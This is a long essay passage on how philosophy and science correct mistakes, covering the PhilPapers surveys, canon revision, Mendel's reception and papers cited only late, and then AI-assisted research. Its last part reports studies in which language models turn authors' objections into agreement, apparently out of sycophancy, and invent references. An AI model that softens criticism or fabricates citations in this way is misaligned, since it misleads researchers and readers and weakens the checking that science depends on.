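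The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran surveys in 2009 and 2020 that can be compared to track changes in philosophers' opinions. The first had 30 questions. According to PhilPapers, the online index of philosophy that hosted it, 3,226 people responded, including students. The main results come from 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments, about 47 per cent of those invited. For the second survey, Bourget and Chalmers asked up to 100 questions and invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, of whom 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. For comparisons over time, they used 648 respondents from 100 departments similar to the original ones. They also looked separately at people who had answered both surveys.

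They measured change by a view's swing. First they took the percentage who endorsed the view and subtracted the average percentage for all the listed views on that question. The swing is the change in this figure between the surveys. These were among the largest, in percentage points:

| View | Comparable departments | Same people |
|---|---|---|
| The standard for "knowing" something is the same in every context | −7.5 | −5.4 |
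| The standard varies with context | +5.1 | +4.1 |
| The correct logic is not the classical one | +6.7 | +4.8 |
| A person can judge an act wrong without any motive to avoid it | +4.4 | 0 |
| Some knowledge does not depend on experience | +4.3 | −1.5 |
| It is wrong to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | +3.1 | +5.9 |

Philosophy's views appear to shift both because philosophers change their minds and because the field's membership changes. Philosophers who answered both surveys moved almost as far as their departments on the standard for knowing. They did not move at all on moral motivation, and they moved slightly in the opposite direction from their departments on knowledge without experience, so the departments' shifts on those two questions must have come from different people answering. Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of the difference between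 the repeat respondents and the departments to younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey.

A swing can exaggerate how many people adopted a view. Support for non-classical logic rose only from 15.4 to 17.0 per cent. Most of its swing comes from a fall in support for classical logic, from 51.6 to 39.8 per cent. The share giving some other answer grew, perhaps partly because the second survey made it easier to endorse more than one answer. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept a common complaint that the listed answers were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

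The trolley result may not reflect a change of mind. The 2020 survey added a question about pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Among respondents who chose one of the two listed answers, 89 per cent of those who had not yet seen the bridge question would divert the trolley, compared with 78 per cent of those who had. In 2009, when there was no bridge question, the figure was 90 per cent. If about half of the respondents saw the bridge question first, the order of the questions could explain the whole shift.

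For most views, the net swing among people who answered twice was less than two points. That fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds but doesn't prove it, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The lower response rate in 2020 could also have produced some of the apparent changes between departments.

Differences by age were modest, as they were among Darwin's contemporaries. Younger philosophers were more likely to think that eating animal products is wrong. This view had the strongest correlation with year of birth, at 0.27, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. They were also somewhat more likely to regard race as social and time travel as possible. None of the 30 questions from 2009 appears in the list of the strongest correlations with age, so retirements alone seem unlikely to settle the older disputes soon.

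### Is this progress?

None of these shifts came close to settling a question. Chalmers (2014) argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have about theirs. In the 2009 survey, only one view, that the external world exists and we can know about it, had more than 80 per cent support. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading view had less than 60 per cent. Chalmers also compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 with the questions in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved another seven, while philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's questions.

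Chalmers's explanation is that mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations that almost nobody will deny, whereas nearly every argument for a positive answer to a big philosophical question has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. The opponents learn what they have to deny and produce a more sophisticated version of their view. Counterexamples therefore work best against exact claims. Even after Church refuted a definition, a positivist could still believe that meaning has something to do with observation.

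On this account, philosophers are good at detecting errors and often accept that a particular version of a theory has failed, but the theory itself usually survives. Chalmers counts negative results as progress, and gives the rejection of the view that knowledge is justified true belief as an example of wide agreement. But 24 per cent still favoured that view in 2020, so even this agreement may have been weaker than it looked.

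Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correction, since a field can agree on something false. Chalmers acknowledges that a growing consensus for atheism is progress only if atheism is true. In the 2020 survey, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion who chose either theism or atheism were theists, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Atheism would therefore win a vote of all these philosophers, but theism would win if only the specialists voted. The survey cannot show whether studying religion makes philosophers believe in God or whether believers are more likely to study it.

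Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, goes much further and argues that philosophers still face the same problems as the earliest Greek thinkers. The Wilson Quarterly's *Philosophy's Inertia* reports that Dietrich draws on Colin McGinn's suggestion that people may be as poorly equipped for philosophical problems as dogs are for human ones, and concludes that disagreement is unavoidable. If so, philosophers only exchange one position for another and never correct anything. That is hard to reconcile with Church's proof, which established something new about Ayer's definition. Dietrich also compares colleagues who see progress to patients who cannot recognise their own illness. This makes the claim harder to correct, because it treats disagreement as a symptom instead of an objection. Only 4 per cent of respondents in 2020 thought that philosophy had made no progress, while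 47 per cent saw a little and 42 per cent a lot.

Daniel Stoljar defends a more optimistic view in *Philosophical Progress* (2017). He argues that a phrase such as "the mind-body problem" names a topic on which philosophers have posed a series of different problems. They have solved some of the earlier ones, but the next problem on the same topic looks so similar that they seem to have made no progress. On this view, correction is common but easy to overlook. For instance, the question of what makes a sentence meaningful is still open, but nobody needs to try Ayer's 1946 answer again. But an optimist can divide problems so finely that every abandoned argument counts as a solution. Chalmers avoids this by asking about the questions that philosophers considered big at the start of a period, before anyone knew which would have answers.

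Philosophers may also make little use of one another's successes. In a 2026 paper summarised in LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, Lewis Ross observes that philosophers divide their work into ever smaller questions, as scientists do, but are reluctant to rely on each other's published findings. This caution limits the damage from a bad argument, because few people will accept its conclusion on trust. It also slows the spread of a good refutation, because each philosopher has to work through it before abandoning the mistaken position.

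## How is a canon revised?

Philosophers can work through a refutation only if they come across it, and that depends largely on what people in their field read. A field's canon is the set of works and authors that its members teach, cite and argue with by default. Every field needs a canon because nobody can read everything. But people then examine the arguments in canonical works repeatedly and hardly look at other works.

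Mistaken omissions from a canon are especially hard to notice because there is no false sentence for a reader to object to, as there would be if a textbook said that David Hume was born in France. If a textbook leaves out every woman who wrote philosophy in the seventeenth century, students may conclude that there were none.

### Four ways to write the history of philosophy

Histories of philosophy do much to determine the canon. In *The Historiography of Philosophy*, Rorty (1984) distinguished four genres of these histories, and writers choose their subjects differently in each.

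In rational reconstruction, philosophers argue with great dead philosophers about present-day problems as they would with colleagues, so they pick people who had something to say about those problems. Rorty saw nothing wrong with correcting the dead. Nobody thinks it unfair to say that Aristotle had a false model of the heavens, so an atheist should be just as willing to say that Leibniz did not know that God does not exist. Rorty thought philosophers hesitate to say such things only because some of their own colleagues make the same mistakes.

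In historical reconstruction, scholars describe past thinkers in terms those thinkers would have accepted, and so choose people who mattered to the debates of the time. The third genre is *Geistesgeschichte*, German for "history of the spirit". Its writers tell a long story in which a series of thinkers leads up to the problems the writers consider important. Canons come mainly from these stories, and anyone who does not fit the plot is left out. Finally, doxographers take the resulting list of names for granted and ask what each person thought about a standard set of topics, including topics that hardly interested that person.

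Rorty wanted to abandon doxography and keep the other three. He also valued a broader intellectual history, which covers what people at the time were reading and arguing about, whether or not anyone now calls those people philosophers. It helps correct the big stories by identifying people they omit.

### Two schools and a synthesis

Most English-speaking philosophy students have learned one of these big stories. In it, the Continental rationalists Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz held that reason can establish substantial truths about the world without relying on experience, while the British empiricists Locke, Berkeley and Hume held that all such knowledge comes from experience. Immanuel Kant then combined the insights of both schools.

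*Empiricism and Rationalism in Nineteenth-Century Histories of Philosophy* (Vanzo, 2016) traces the story of rationalists and empiricists to a sketch by Kant in the late eighteenth century. Kant did not count Descartes or Spinoza among the rationalists or Berkeley among the empiricists, and he considered himself a special kind of rationalist. His follower Karl Leonhard Reinhold was the first to place him above both schools. Around 1800 two other Kantians, Wilhelm Gottlieb Tennemann and Johann Gottlieb Buhle, expanded the sketch into full histories. The story thus began as *Geistesgeschichte* by Kantians, with Kant as its endpoint.

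For most of the nineteenth century it was only one of several stories. The most popular history of philosophy in English was by Albert Schwegler, a follower of Hegel, and publishers reprinted its two translations 36 times. Schwegler grouped Leibniz with Berkeley as idealists and Locke with Hume as realists. In 1886 the American philosopher Nicholas Murray Butler remarked that no two historians gave exactly the same sequence.

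The story of two schools, Continental rationalism and British empiricism, became standard between 1895 and 1915. Publishers reprinted the main Hegelian histories at least 24 times between 1880 and 1899, but only seven times in the next twenty years. By 1913 most American colleges with a developed philosophy department offered courses on one school or the other. Vanzo attributes the story's success partly to convenience. Six authors in two groups of three make a tidy course, and teachers of any persuasion could use the story. Bertrand Russell, for example, could praise the empiricists and treat Kant as an unfortunate interlude. These advantages would have helped the story spread whether or not it was true.

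Few scholars questioned the division of early modern philosophers into rationalists and empiricists until 1981, when Louis Loeb and David Fate Norton independently published influential criticisms of it. They and later critics argued that the division hid how much supposed opponents had in common. Berkeley, classed as an empiricist, shared important views with the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, classed as a rationalist, and Descartes, another supposed rationalist, did a good deal of empirical science. The focus on knowledge also drew attention away from politics and natural philosophy, the forerunner of natural science. The grouping affects how we see later philosophers too. Hume is easy to see as a forerunner of Ayer if he was Locke's successor, but this is much harder if he belonged to a line of sceptics running from Descartes through Pierre Bayle.

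The critics also made mistakes. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Ayer, Anscombe and Empiricism*, dated the idea of a single British empiricist tradition to the middle of the nineteenth century. Others blamed particular philosophers for the story, including Thomas Reid and Thomas Hill Green, as Norton did in 1981. Alexander Klein showed in a 2007 dissertation, 26 years after Norton's claim, that the two categories are foreign to Green's 299-page introduction to Hume, which uses the word "empiricism" only four times, always about Locke. Vanzo's article, published 35 years after Norton's claim, showed that Reid had grouped Locke, Berkeley and Hume with Descartes.

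The story had been standard for two-thirds of a century before the first influential attacks on it, and in 2016 Vanzo still found it widespread in textbooks and entrenched in the curriculum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *British Empiricism* keeps the label but applies it to anyone who traces all ideas to experience. Some such label may be unavoidable. *Hume's Legacy and the Idea of British Empiricism* points out that historians generally need a wider framework to make sense of particular events. Vanzo leaves open whether the standard story is more accurate than its rivals, since showing that people adopted it for convenience does not show that it is false.

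### Disappearing ink

Margaret Cavendish, an English duchess who belonged to neither of the two schools, published *Observations upon Experimental Philosophy* in 1666. She argued that nature consists entirely of matter that moves itself and perceives, and that microscopes, then the latest scientific instrument, could mislead the people who relied on them.

Sandrine Bergès explains that women had all but vanished from histories of philosophy by the nineteenth century. The story of two schools became standard only later, so it cannot have caused this, but it probably helped to keep women out. *Fighting to be seen*, which describes research at McMaster University, suggests that historians left women out both because they were women and because their interests did not fit the standard narrative.

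Eileen O'Neill set out to reverse this in a 1998 essay, "Disappearing Ink". In 46 pages she gave the names, major works and main claims of dozens of women who had published philosophy in the early modern period, according to the publisher's description on AbeBooks. Many had corresponded with the famous men of the time. The number of women was part of the argument, because one or two might have been exceptions, but dozens showed that the standard picture of who had done philosophy was wrong.

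O'Neill then edited the *Observations* herself. Cambridge published her edition in 2001, 335 years after the work first appeared, and LoveReading's *Books By Eileen O'Neill* lists it as the first scholarly edition. Progress after that was slow. In 2005 O'Neill and Christia Mercer published a collection that they called a snapshot of the state of the art. Margaret Osler, reviewing it in *Early Modern Philosophy*, found "many of the usual suspects" and "a couple of new faces", including Damaris Masham, whom people had known mainly as Locke's companion. In 2021 Lisa Shapiro and Marcy Lascano, O'Neill's co-editor on *Feminist History of Philosophy*, published an anthology of early modern texts for students that includes women alongside the usual authors. Project Vox, a website based at Duke University, offers material for teaching the work of women philosophers.

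The correction lag, from the women's disappearance to O'Neill's essay, was therefore about two centuries. A scholarly edition of Cavendish followed three years after the essay, and the anthology 23 years after it. The anthology makes the women's work easy to assign but doesn't show that teachers assign it, so the lag may continue in many classrooms. The blog post *Map* quotes a review of O'Neill's work by the political theorist Geertje Bol, who discovered the essay only as a graduate student, after years of studying "Great White Men".

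### How neglected was Mendel?

Scientists can also overlook work that later becomes central to their field. Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, crossed tall pea plants with short ones, and all the offspring were tall. When these fertilised themselves, about three-quarters of the next generation were tall and a quarter short. Geneticists concluded from the experiments that each plant carries two factors for height and passes on one of them at random. A plant is short only if it inherits the "short" factor from both sides, and the chance of that is a half times a half, or one quarter.

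Mendel presented the work in 1865 and published it the following year. The paper was available and mentioned in other works before 1900, although in the traditional account nobody noticed it until Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich Tschermak rediscovered it that year. *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics* (Gliboff, 2015) notes that the journal had more than 300 subscribers and that major European research libraries held copies. *The Reification of Mendel* (Brannigan, 1979) lists eight works that mentioned the paper before 1900, and *Some Oddities on the Early Origins and Inspirations of Mendel's Experiments* (Mielewczik, Moll-Mielewczik and colleagues, 2022) reports a citation that earlier historians missed.

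Few of these authors saw any significance in the ratios. Wilhelm Focke, who cited the pea experiments fifteen times in an 1881 book on plant hybrids, wrote only that Mendel "believed that he found constant numerical proportions". Three of the others copied the reference from Focke. Only Ivan Schmalhausen appears to have understood how the ratios arose, and his discussion was in an appendix to a master's thesis in St Petersburg.

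Botanists had some good reasons for paying little attention to Mendel's paper. According to Gliboff, they knew of too many exceptions to take his results for a general law. Willow hybrids bred true instead of separating into the parental types, and Mendel himself had crossed string beans and got flowers in a range of colours instead of two. Brannigan adds that Mendel's contemporaries wanted to know whether hybrids could become new species, so they noticed mainly that his peas tended to revert to the parental forms, as they had expected. Botanists had access to the paper, but they weren't asking a question that made its central result important.

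By 1900 they had that question, along with some personal motives. De Vries's first announcement of the ratios did not mention Mendel. Correns received it on 21 April and by the following evening had written a reply naming the discovery after Mendel. Brannigan argues that this softened Correns's defeat, because it meant de Vries had not been first either. In England, William Bateson used Mendel's work in a dispute about whether evolution proceeds by small steps or by jumps.

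The legend that Mendel's work was totally neglected has been slow to fade. *The dominant findings of a recessive man*, an article from 2023, still states that nobody cited Mendel during his lifetime, although Brannigan had listed several such citations 44 years earlier. Gliboff suggests in another essay on Mendel that the legend makes later geneticists seem more open to new ideas.

### Papers that sleep for decades

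Mendel's paper is a famous example of what researchers call a Sleeping Beauty, a publication that attracts little attention for years and then a great deal. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) searched 22 million papers for others.

They gave each paper a "beauty coefficient", which was higher the longer a paper went with few citations and the higher its later peak. To calculate it, they drew a straight line from the number of citations in the paper's first year to the number in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they divided the gap between the line and the actual number of citations by the actual number (or by 1 if there were none), then added up the results. A paper with no citations for ten years and then a peak of 20 scores 90. If it had received two a year before the peak, it would score 40.5, and if its citations had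 grown by the same number each year, it would score zero.

These are five of the fifteen highest-scoring papers:

| Paper | Published | Awoke | Years asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces | 1906 | 2002 | 96 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 49 |
| Pearson on fitting lines and planes to data | 1901 | 2002 | 101 |
| Wilson on estimating a proportion from a sample | 1927 | 1999 | 72 |
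| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 | 59 |

Most papers had low scores, but no clear gap separated ordinary papers from Sleeping Beauties, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree. The recognition often came from other fields. For about 80 per cent of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. An anthropologist's 1977 study of a small social network, for instance, became famous some thirty years later, after researchers in network science used it to test their methods.

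A paper can be well known despite having few citations. Niels Bohr answered Einstein and his co-authors within months, and physicists knew their argument long before 1994. A paper can also gain citations late because its subject has become more useful, even if the field had not been wrong before. Graphite oxide, for example, became much more useful once people wanted to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

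The data also cannot show how many good papers never woke up. Ke and colleagues had to leave out nearly 13 million of the database's 35 million papers because they had no citations. Most of these may have deserved none, but the counts can't show which. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) reports that the longer a deeply neglected paper sleeps, the less likely it is to wake. Any person or language model that picks references by their past citations will tend to overlook such papers.

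### What a revision needs

Each of the three revisions needed texts that had survived, a reader with an unusual question, somewhere to publish the answer and teachers willing to use it:

| | Two schools of philosophy | Cavendish | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving texts | The philosophers' books and old textbooks | Her printed works | His 1866 paper |
| New question | Were there really two schools? | What happened to the women? | Why do hybrids produce these ratios? |
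| Venue | A new journal and a university press (1981) | A book on feminist philosophy (1998) | German and French journals (1900) |
| Teaching | Old story still common in 2016 | Student anthology (2021) | Textbook, Punnett's *Mendelism* (1905) |

A work's survival can depend on luck. Mendel's notes were lost after his death (van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis, 2018, *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*), so the printed paper was almost all that later readers had. It is quite possible that a hostile critic helped bring it to their attention. In the 1869 citation that Mielewczik and colleagues discovered, the botanist Johann Nepomuk Bayer scoffed at Mendel's idea of dominant traits in a passage on bramble hybrids. Focke specialised in brambles and could have learned of Mendel from that passage. De Vries later said that he had found Mendel through a bibliography whose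 author had copied the reference from Focke. The link between Bayer and Focke is conjecture, however, and in another account a friend sent de Vries the paper.

Readers with unusual questions also need the freedom to pursue them. In The Lily's *Women contributed a great deal to modern philosophy*, a philosopher recalls wondering as a student what had happened to a forgotten woman thinker. The philosopher then wrote a dissertation on Kant and returned to the question only after becoming "more secure in my career".

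Teaching changed fastest in Mendel's case, probably because genetics was a new subject with no established syllabus. By contrast, a philosophy teacher with a twelve-week course has to drop another philosopher to add Cavendish.

### Present values

Critics of canon revision can argue that it follows present values as much as evidence. Feminism gave O'Neill's generation a reason to look for women, much as loyalty to Kant gave Tennemann a reason to write a history that ended with Kant. On this view, a later generation with different values will revise the canon again, and none of these revisions necessarily brings it closer to the truth.

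The objection that a revised canon reflects its revisers' values is better answered by separating what happened from what is worth teaching than by replying that the old canon reflected values too, which would make both suspect. Women published philosophy in the seventeenth century, and their books prove it regardless of why anyone looked for them. A history that implies otherwise contains an error, and O'Neill corrected it. Whether Cavendish deserves a week of class time that used to go to Berkeley depends partly on which questions a teacher considers important, which archival evidence can't settle.

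People's values can also lead them to search the literature without determining what they find. Bateson wanted to use Mendel's paper to support his side, but his opponents could read it too. One of them, the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, searched the older breeding literature in 1902 for cases that contradicted Mendel's laws. Gliboff describes how Bateson and the other Mendelians then studied the same forgotten cases to find out how the laws needed to change.

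A revision is more suspect if it adds only authors whom today's readers find agreeable. Cavendish was a royalist who defended social hierarchy, so shared politics are unlikely to explain her return to the canon.

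## What changes when AI drafts the arguments?

Eileen O'Neill had to read dozens of neglected books to write 46 pages about women philosophers. A language model can draft 46 pages in minutes, and many scientists now use one for their writing. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision. They may have checked other answers on their own, so they didn't necessarily accept the remaining two-thirds on trust.

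Whether this helps or harms correction depends partly on what researchers do with the time they save.

### More papers, less finished

Many researchers hope to spend the time AI saves them thinking harder and checking more. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to doubt that they will. They assume an ideal AI that saves time, costs almost nothing and adds no mistakes, so any harm in their model comes from how researchers respond to working faster.

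The mathematics comes from a theory about foraging animals. A bird in a berry bush finds berries more slowly the longer it stays, and it should leave once it could do better by flying on. The closer the next bush is, the sooner it should leave.

In the model, a researcher spends a period *s* finding out how valuable a project is, then drops or develops it. Publishing takes a fixed amount of work *a*, such as drawing figures and formatting references. Any further time *b* is optional and goes on work such as follow-up experiments or ruling out other explanations. Each extra week of it adds less than the week before. The researcher should stop when another week on the paper would add less value than their average week of research. AI raises that average, which is the opportunity cost of the researcher's time.

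A simplified version, in which all projects are equally valuable, shows the size of the effect. Let thoroughness, the share of a project's possible value that the researcher achieves, be 1 − e^(−*b*), with time in months. The value produced per month is then

(1 − e^(−*b*)) ÷ (*s* + *a* + *b*),

which is highest when e^*b* = 1 + *s* + *a* + *b*. Suppose that discovery takes three months without AI and the required work takes one:

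| | Optional work per paper | Thoroughness | Papers per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.94 months | 86% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| AI cuts discovery to one month | 1.51 months | 78% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| AI doubles the speed of optional work | 1.22 months | 91% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| AI doubles the speed of everything | 0.97 months | 86% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

When AI shortens discovery, the researcher publishes 69 per cent more papers, but their total value rises by only 54 per cent because each paper is less fully developed.

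Thoroughness in this model measures value, not accuracy, but the work that researchers skip may include the test that would have exposed a mistake. The unfinished share of each paper rises from 14 to 22 per cent and the number of papers also grows, so the total work skipped per year is 2.6 times as large. If errors increased in proportion, critics would have to work 2.6 times as fast to keep up.

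The third row is an important exception. Duede and colleagues prove that when AI speeds up the optional work itself, every project that researchers publish becomes more thorough. Researchers do more of this work in less time. An AI that searches for counterexamples or reruns an analysis under different assumptions would have this effect. If AI speeds up every stage equally, as in the last row, thoroughness stays the same and researchers publish more.

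In the full model, projects differ in value, so researchers also choose which ones to publish. Faster discovery makes them pickier because starting again takes less time, while faster writing makes them less picky because even a weak project becomes worth writing up. Duede and colleagues expect researchers to become pickier in some technical fields and less picky in disciplines based on fieldwork, where AI mostly helps people analyse and write up what they have already collected.

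The pressure to skip optional work may be weaker than it appears from the table. In the second row, a researcher who kept doing 1.94 months of optional work on every paper would lose only 2 per cent of the value per year, but would publish 3.0 papers instead of 3.4. That is a small loss for someone who cares about the quality of the work, but a researcher whose employer counts papers would do best in this model to skip the optional work almost entirely. Institutional rewards may therefore matter more than the technology. Duede and colleagues hold those rewards fixed, which they consider realistic only in the short run.

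Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. This fits the model's prediction that they will do more, but "more research" could also mean further work on the same papers.

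### Papers that nobody checks

Readers also have to respond when papers become easy to write. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. They know each author's reputation, defined as the probability that the author's papers are correct.

Suppose a reader gains 1 point by using a correct result, loses 2 by using a wrong one, and spends time worth 0.2 points checking a paper. Readers should then ignore authors whose papers are right less than 20 per cent of the time, because checks would too rarely find a correct result to justify the time. They should trust authors who are right at least 90 per cent of the time, and check everyone in between. But readers have limited time, so as papers multiply, each check displaces more of the others, and the time it takes is in effect worth more. If that time is worth 0.6 points,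 readers check only authors who are right between 60 and 70 per cent of the time.

Readers therefore skip unknown authors and accept what eminent ones write without checking it. Both happened long before AI. Lykoudis could not get his evidence on ulcers published, and chemists accepted Liebig's claims without review. In Kuhle's model, both become the norm when writing takes little effort. In the same model, readers start to check both groups again if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

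The model's assumption that reputations are accurate is optimistic. A researcher who earned a reputation by working slowly may keep it for years after starting to publish quickly with AI.

### Criticism that drops out of the draft

A scientist who asks a language model to draft a paragraph may also get the model's choice of whom to cite and whether to disagree with them. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how these choices differ from those of human authors. The researchers took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing, removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time, and asked six language models to fill each gap. Each model saw the paper's title, the conference and year, the section heading, the sentences just before and after the gap, and the number of works cited in the removed sentence. It had to suggest the same number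 of real works and write a new sentence citing them. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the removed sentences.

Another language model then classified the original and replacement sentences as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it. It did not see which work each sentence cited. Of the human authors' citations, 21 per cent were supporting, 19 per cent contrasting and 60 per cent neutral. All six models produced fewer contrasting citations:

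| | Contrasting citations | Human contrasts that the model kept | References found in a large database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 19% | – | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% | 40% |

One of the papers, on AI agents that work with people, stated that language models lack a functional theory of mind, meaning that they cannot use their reasoning about other minds to make decisions. In the same gap, GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that language models can show abilities resembling theory of mind. The new sentence fits the surrounding text, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that it replaced an objection.

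Such reversals usually turned disagreement into support. The models replaced 13 to 31 per cent of the contrasting sentences with supporting ones, but only 4 to 8 per cent of the supporting sentences with contrasting ones. They were even less likely to express disagreement in discussion sections, where authors usually have to rely on argument alone, than elsewhere in a paper.

The models had much less information than the authors, which probably explains some of the difference. A model that sees two sentences often cannot tell that the author was about to object. But if the models had only been guessing, they should have favoured neutral citations, the most common kind. Instead, five of the six wrote more supporting citations than the human authors, in GPT-5.1's case 41 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest the cause may be sycophancy, the tendency of language models to be agreeable. Giving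 GPT-5.1 a live web search made almost no difference.

The result does not seem to be an artefact of the classifier either. Three people labelled 77 of the original sentences and GPT-5.1's replacements for them. Based on the majority label for each sentence, the share of contrasting citations fell from 26 to 18 per cent and the share of supporting ones rose from 37 to 55 per cent.

There are better reasons for caution about applying the result to science as a whole. All the papers come from one field. Several of the models were already old when the study appeared in September 2026, and even the newest, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, are about a year behind the current ones. The contrasting category also includes harmless comparisons, as it did in the research on ageing scientists. And researchers who use AI to draft a paper can tell it what they want to criticise. On the other hand, some of the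 "human" sentences from 2025 were probably written with AI help, which would make the measured gap too small.

The models also cited different works than the human authors did. The works they cited in support had up to 4.5 times as many citations, and the works they disagreed with were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. That is a large gap in this field, where the works human authors disagreed with were only about two years old on average. If researchers left these choices to a model, an error in a recent or obscure paper would probably go unchallenged for longer. Different models may also favour the same works, which would further narrow the range of works cited.

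The models did better than human authors at citing work from outside an author's own circle. Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers, linking people who had published together, and counted the steps between the citing and cited authors. The average was 3.4 steps for human authors and 3.7 to 3.9 for the models. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7 to 10 per cent of the time, most often for support, whereas no model did so more than 1.6 per cent of the time. An author who would otherwise cite friends might therefore come across an outsider's work, as Longino would have wanted. But famous authors are distant from most people who cite them, so the models' preference for well-known papers may explain some of the difference. The network also misses many people with few publications, and only about a quarter of the human citations could be traced through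 it.

### References to papers that do not exist

Some of the references that Liu and colleagues could not find in the database were probably invented. A language model writes references the same way it writes any other text, so it can combine a plausible author, title and journal into a citation for a paper that doesn't exist.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields without letting them search the web, then looked for the references in three databases. The share that could not be verified ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Many of the unverified references were distorted versions of real works. With a looser standard for matching titles, authors and years, the range fell to between 9 and 24 per cent, and only 6 per cent of the unverified references bore no real resemblance to any indexed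 work. All ten models did worse when asked for recent works than for classic ones.

Authors catch many of these mistakes or avoid them by using search tools, so the rates in actual papers are far lower. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Even before chatbots, a small and steady share of references matched no known title, usually because of odd formatting or an obscure source. Zhao and colleagues treated the increase above that level as the work of AI. They therefore estimate how many references are inventions without having to prove it for any particular one. By August 2025 the rates were:

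| Collection | Contents | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Many papers contained one or two, and in few papers were most of the references invented. Invented references were more common in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI, papers by small teams, and papers by authors with few earlier publications.

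Existing checks stopped only a minority of invented references. An estimated 79 per cent of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically examine reference lists. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints with their journal versions and found that 85 per cent of the references that matched no known work were still there.

A reference should let readers check a claim. It also suggests that the author has read the source, although that was never certain. Three of the botanists who cited Mendel before 1900 had copied the reference from Focke. But Mendel's paper existed, and anyone who followed the reference would have found it. An invented reference bypasses this check because it makes a claim look supported when there is no source to read.

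Invented titles are at least easy to detect, because a program can look up every reference before a paper is published. Journals could require this check with little effort. But detection may become harder, since some invented titles already have Google Scholar entries, created when other papers cited them. Naser also found that when at least three models generated the same title, it was real about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when only one did. Requiring such agreement would help filter out inventions, but it would also remove real papers that only one model generates.

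Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real paper for something it does not show is a more common problem and is harder to detect. Somebody has to read the paper to catch it, or have a machine read it reliably.

### Hypotheses waiting for a test

AI can also propose more ideas than anyone has time to test. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Respondents also reported a substantial need for ways to verify AI output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. One reason is that AI saves less time at the laboratory bench than at the desk, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

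A modest increase in hypotheses can make a backlog grow much faster. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a year but comes up with twelve falls behind by two a year. If AI helps it come up with twenty, it falls behind by ten, so the backlog grows five times as fast even though the number of hypotheses has less than doubled.

Scientists benefit from a backlog of untested ideas because it gives them more to choose from, especially if they can predict which are worth testing. The danger is that people will rely on a hypothesis before anyone has tested it. Liebig's theory of muscle was in most of the textbooks, even though it went untested for 23 years. AI can now give any hypothesis a confident explanation and a long list of references, so readers may find it harder to tell an untested idea from a finding.

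### Asking authors to explain their own papers

A well-written paper used to be evidence that somebody had at least put in some work. It no longer is, so some institutions have begun to test whether authors understand what they submit. Theoretical computer scientists have gone furthest, probably because AI already proves major theorems in their field.

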